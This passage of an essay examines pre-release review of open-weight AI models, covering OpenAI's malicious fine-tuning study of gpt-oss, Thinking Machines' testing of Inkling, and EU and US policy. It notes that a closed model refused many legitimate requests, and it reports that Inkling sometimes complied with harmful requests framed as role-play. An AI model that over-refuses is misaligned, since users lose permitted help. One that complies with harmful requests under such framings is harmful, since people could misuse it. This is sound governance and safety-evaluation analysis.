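University ethics boards, called institutional review boards in the United States, oversee research on people. The Partnership on AI, an association of technology companies, academics and civil society groups, notes that these boards protect the people who take part in a study and generally do their work before it starts. Under US federal rules, the boards should not count the long-range effects of applying new knowledge among a study's risks. If Kilcher had worked at a university, its board could have refused to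 let him run bots on people who had not agreed to take part, but it would have had no clear reason to examine the upload of GPT-4chan's weights.

AI conferences are closer to biology's journals, because researchers present much of their best work at them. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest, began to require authors to describe the broader effects of their work, good and bad. It received roughly 9,500 papers that year. It rejected four of them on ethical grounds after consulting ethics advisers, according to Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*.

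The next year NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist, which asks authors whether they have discussed possible negative effects. They may answer no and explain why. The checklist takes less time but is easier to treat as paperwork. Under either system, the conference could reject a paper but could not stop its authors from uploading the model. Kilcher announced GPT-4chan in a video, so no conference had a paper to review.

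A hosting site controls uploads to its own pages. Hugging Face first restricted access to GPT-4chan and later blocked it, which shows that a site can act within days, but that copies can spread before it does.

In 2021 the Partnership on AI published six recommendations for researchers, research leaders and conferences. It asked researchers to disclose the possible harms of their work and to discuss them routinely. It asked research leaders to look for harms earlier in a project and to credit staff who found them. It asked conferences to consider harms in peer review and to set up a separate process for risky papers.

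The association also foresaw problems with such reviews. Researchers might avoid a slow review, and small organisations might be unable to afford one. A conference might reject a careful team's paper because the team had withheld its data. A company might present its wish to protect intellectual property as social responsibility, which also worried Crootof.

### What researchers said they wanted

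Zhang and colleagues surveyed authors from two leading AI conferences in September and October 2019, while OpenAI was releasing GPT-2 in stages. Of the 3,030 researchers they contacted, 524 completed at least part of the survey. Fifty-nine percent agreed that research institutions should review work before publication, 20% strongly and 39% somewhat.

The question described review as a strong norm or policy of serious, informed discussion about the ethics of publishing. It did not mention a body that could forbid publication, so agreement is weak evidence that researchers would accept an outside veto.

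In the survey, 84% of researchers said that researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. On average, respondents thought sharing models, code and training data should be encouraged but not required. A developer who publishes a paper but withholds the weights would not break the norm that most of these researchers supported.

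The survey's response rate was only 17%, and respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work at universities. The survey also predates ChatGPT, so opinions may have changed a great deal. It still shows that the field had no settled expectation that weights would be open before the current dispute began.

Researchers rated how much they trusted different bodies to act in the public interest, on a scale from 0 to 3. Non-governmental scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations averaged above 2, while national governments and militaries scored much lower. Zhang and colleagues point out that the bodies researchers trusted most had little power over AI development.

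### Two proposals for outside review

In May 2022, a few weeks before Kilcher released GPT-4chan, Percy Liang, Rob Reich and two colleagues at Stanford proposed a review board for the release of large models. A developer would announce which models it was willing to share, and a researcher would apply by describing the purpose of the work, the kind of access it required and a plan for managing the risks. The board would review the application and make a recommendation, but the developer would make the final decision.

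The proposed review board would have helped with two problems that had troubled biologists, that nobody might read the applications and that the developer would be the only judge of its critics. But the proposal suits access on request better than a public download, which has no applicants to review. It also depended on developers choosing to take part, and they did not adopt it as a common procedure. Liang and Reich therefore had no board to refer Kilcher to when they condemned him that June.

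In *Affirmative Safety* (2024), Akash Wasil and colleagues argued for a stricter rule, under which anyone who develops or deploys a high-risk AI system would have to present evidence that its catastrophic risks stay below limits set by a regulator. This would shift the burden of proof to the developer from critics of a release, who usually have to show that it is dangerous.

Under the proposal, a developer of open weights would have to account for every alteration that users might make, and few could do this convincingly for a very capable model. Supporters could argue that this difficulty is a reason for caution, but opponents could fairly say that the proposal would in effect ban powerful open models. It would hardly affect a small hateful chatbot, because the chatbot's harms are not catastrophic.

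### OpenAI's test before gpt-oss

Without an outside board, developers mostly review their own models. OpenAI did this before it released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how dangerous gpt-oss could become after a skilled attacker altered it, whereas many safety tests measure how often a finished model refuses harmful requests.

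Researchers at OpenAI trained versions of gpt-oss to perform as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity, an approach they called malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating a biological threat and let the model browse the web during training. For cybersecurity, the model wrote and ran code to solve "capture the flag" exercises, in which players break into a practice system to find hidden text. The researchers then compared the altered versions with other open and closed models on tests of dangerous capabilities.

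*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports in its later conference version that, even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which its internal policy calls for stronger safeguards. The altered gpt-oss may have been slightly more capable in biology than existing open models, but the researchers concluded that it did not substantially advance their capabilities. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

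Estimating what attackers could achieve with the model was a much better test for open weights than counting refusals. OpenAI knew the model well and had more expertise and computing power than most attackers, so its estimate probably exceeded what they could have achieved at the time. But the estimate can only get less reliable with age, because people may find better ways to train the model or connect it to better tools.

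OpenAI set the danger level, ran the tests and decided whether the result was good enough. Outside experts commented on the method but had no vote in the decision. The company earns its money from closed models, so it may have had less to gain from releasing an open model than a developer whose business depends on them. It still had a reason to want a favourable result, because an open model could win over developers who might otherwise choose a Chinese one.

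### Thinking Machines' review of Inkling

Thinking Machines, a company led by former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, used more outside testers. In July 2026 it released Inkling, a model with 975 billion weights that accepts text, images and sound. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explains that the company mainly considered whether the release would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The company also considered whether Inkling's image and sound input, or the ease of customising it, would make a harmful capability easier to use.

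The company ran three groups of internal tests. The first tested what the model knew about cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether it could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. The second covered a broad range of misuse, including tasks in which the model could operate other software. The third paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and sound. Inkling's results were similar to those of other open models in all three groups.

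Four outside organisations received early access:

| Tester | What it looked for |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | Replies that broke the company's rules for the model |
| Handshake AI | Unsafe behaviour towards vulnerable users, including on suicide, eating disorders and child safety |
| FAR.AI | Dangerous abilities in weapons and cybersecurity |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested |

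Handshake AI's work is especially relevant to conversational models. In 2021, Dinan and colleagues knew of no open tool for detecting when a chatbot user needed emergency help. By 2026, a developer could at least hire people to check such conversations for bad advice before a release.

Thinking Machines carried out a fine-tuning study to estimate the worst-case capabilities of its model Inkling, and tested versions with their refusals suppressed. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) concludes that the model added no material risk to what was already available. It acknowledges that Inkling sometimes complied with harmful requests presented as role-play or worded indirectly, and recommends adding separate filters, which a business might install but someone who wants harmful replies would not.

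The model card also compares Inkling with five other open models on a set of adversarial prompts called FORTRESS, where a higher score means safer behaviour. Inkling scored 78.0%, and the others scored between 36.0% and 77.6%. Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5 scored 96.0%, but on the harmless prompts it scored 55.1% to Inkling's 95.9%, apparently because it refused many legitimate requests. These scores are useful for choosing a customer chatbot, but they measure models with their refusals still in place.

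Outside testing made the review more credible, but Thinking Machines chose the testers and summarised their findings itself. The day after the release, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that the model card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies (Willison, 2026). The company published its longer explanation on 31 July, sixteen days after the weights, when it was too late for anyone who found a flaw in its reasoning to affect the decision.

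Thinking Machines held back the weights of Inkling-Small, a smaller version of its Inkling model, until it had finished testing that version. The company had a commercial reason to publish, because it sells a fine-tuning service called Tinker. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that customers could fine-tune Inkling on Tinker from the day the model launched.

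### When each developer compares itself with the last release

OpenAI and Thinking Machines compared their models with ones people could already download, a standard that changes whenever anyone publishes a more dangerous model.

Inkling's rivals in July included GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3, released in August, was better at hacking. A model with hacking abilities between the two would have stood out as a new danger in July. By September, its developer could have truthfully reported that it added nothing to what was available, even though it was no safer. When releases are judged against existing models, the least cautious developer therefore sets the limit for everyone else.

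People can use the same reasoning to excuse releasing hateful models. Copies of GPT-4chan remained online after Hugging Face blocked it, so anyone who later trained a model on 4chan posts could argue that people already had one. The argument is mostly right for a nearly identical model, but it is weaker if the new model writes more convincingly, runs on cheaper hardware or is easier to find. Thinking Machines was therefore right to consider ease of use as well as capability.

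A developer could avoid this drift by also setting a fixed limit. OpenAI partly did so when it compared gpt-oss with its own "High" level, though a company can revise its own limit. Wasil and colleagues proposed that a regulator set the limit, which would make it harder to change. But a fixed limit can lead a developer to withhold a model when an equivalent one is already public.

Developers also have no agreed way to measure marginal risk. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* lists worst-case and marginal risk among the open research questions the company wants to fund. The company had relied on estimates of both when it released Inkling.

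### The European Union's powers

The European Union has unusually strong legal powers over AI models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks. It can demand information from a developer, test the developer's model, and order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

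The Act exempts developers who publish a model's weights under a free and open-source licence from preparing some of the technical documents required of other developers. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply if the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are open.

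Developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model, and an order to recall weights would not reach copies that people have already downloaded. The Commission's strongest powers are therefore least effective against open-weight releases. The prospect of a fine might still persuade a large company to test more carefully before release.

Small models can fall outside these rules. The Commission's guidelines use 10^23 training calculations as a rough minimum for a general-purpose model. Training GPT-J took about 1.5 × 10^22, roughly a seventh of that, and Kilcher's fine-tuning added little, so the rules on general-purpose models would probably not have covered GPT-4chan.

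### Voluntary review in the United States

The US government's review is formally voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 invited developers of the most capable models to give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release. According to the law firm Skadden's summary, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing or approval of releases.

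The framework that officials drew up in August covers only closed models. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it applies to state-of-the-art models that pose a national security risk, but does not clearly define either term. It is also not meant to restrict open models once they have been released. Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to include open models when they became as capable as the best closed ones. Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) pointed out that the government had still not published the framework by mid-October, so outsiders could not check what it covered.

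The US government has been much firmer with closed models, whose release it can still reverse. In June it applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to remove them from public access. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that after that the framework was voluntary in name only. Officials could make the models unavailable because they ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. If the company had published the weights, other people could have kept running the models.

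### Restrictions on Chinese models

Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that American officials also considered restricting Chinese open-weight models in 2025. The Commerce Department considered putting Chinese developers on its Entity List, which would have cut off American access without a licence. The White House considered letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who did not want regulation to hold back innovation stopped these plans.

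The ideas came up again in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, a cheap model that came close to the best American ones on some measures. British and American government testers soon reported that it was significantly worse at hacking than other leading models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Their evaluation was useful evidence that panic was unwarranted, but it came after the launch.

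By November the government was discussing a milder measure. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a plan to make companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials had not yet restricted the models or punished their developers.

None of these measures amounts to a review of a release. They could reduce the number of American businesses that use a model, but the weights would remain available to everyone else. They also respond to where a model comes from, which is a poor guide to what it can do.

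### The letter and Anthropic's reply

In response to the talk of a ban, 25 companies and other organisations signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) on 24 July. They accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and altered versions are hard to trace. But they oppose prohibition, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that open weights let more people examine a model and find its flaws. They also warn that a few closed models would become single points of failure, and ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open ones.

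Most of the signatories would gain from this policy. Nvidia sells the chips that run the models, and Dell sells the computers. Meta and Mistral publish weights, Hugging Face hosts them, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups that use them. Other customers have lobbied separately. TechCentral.ie's *US v China* reports that 179 start-ups wrote to the administration against strict limits on foreign models, calling the limits "a tax on intelligence". In December a software trade group, the Business Software Alliance, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open models, citing lower costs among its reasons (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

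Google and OpenAI, which mainly sell access to closed models, signed the letter a day or two after it appeared. OpenAI's signature was more surprising, because Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported that same week that OpenAI and Anthropic both opposed open models. Signing did not commit OpenAI to publishing anything.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Amodei, said a ban would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses. He called instead for mandatory pre-release testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He also wanted stricter controls on selling chips to China and action against industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output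 of a better one.

Amodei's main disagreement with the letter is about who benefits from open weights. The signatories expect wide access to help defenders, while Anthropic says in its statement that it is at least as likely to help attackers. Amodei worries that a capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, whereas a defence might take years. He wants tests to settle the question. Pre-release tests could show what a model can do but not how quickly defenders would respond, so they would leave some of the disagreement unresolved.

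Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal. Axios reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House, had accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI were expected to go public within months, which gave them another reason to worry about cheap competitors. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an Astral Codex Ten essay on the dispute, calls Anthropic's statement ambiguous.

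The ambiguity is mostly about what happens when an open model fails a test. A closed model's developer could add filters and monitoring and try again, but an open model's developer might have no safeguard that users couldn't remove, in which case a mandatory test would effectively ban publishing that model. Amodei mentions research on training methods that might make open models safer, but does not say what should happen if those methods fail. The letter's signatories accept that the risks are real, but they also don't say which model they would keep private.

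### Which of biology's weaknesses recur

Several weaknesses of biology's reviews have reappeared in the review of AI models. The people who want to publish still make the first judgement, as a project's lead scientist did under the NSABB's proposed procedure. "State-of-the-art" has no numerical threshold, just as "reasonably anticipated" had none. The White House has kept its framework private, much as HHS told the public little about its reviews of dangerous pathogens. The rules in both fields also have large gaps. US biology policy mostly does not cover privately funded work, and US model review does not cover open weights.

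Commercial interest is a bigger problem in reviewing AI models than in reviewing biology research. Biologists want credit for their discoveries, and the NIH helped review bird flu studies it had paid for, but neither stood to lose a market to a competitor. In the dispute over open weights, nearly everyone with the expertise to judge a model sells models, hosts them or builds products on them.

Reviewers of AI models can test the danger directly. The NSABB's members could not find out how Fouchier's virus would affect people, and they disagreed about what its effects on ferrets meant. OpenAI, by contrast, could make a dangerous version of its own model, measure its capabilities and keep it private. An outside tester could repeat the work in days. Reviewers can still learn little from these tests about what an attacker could accomplish in a real laboratory, but they have much more evidence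 than the board had.

AI models are also easier to share with reviewers. The NSABB needed export licences to reconsider its advice, whereas Thinking Machines simply gave four organisations early access to Inkling.

In biology, the main review now happens at an earlier stage. Since 2012, US agencies have been able to refuse to fund a dangerous experiment before it begins. OpenAI and Thinking Machines tested their models after paying to train them, when they had the most to lose from not releasing them.
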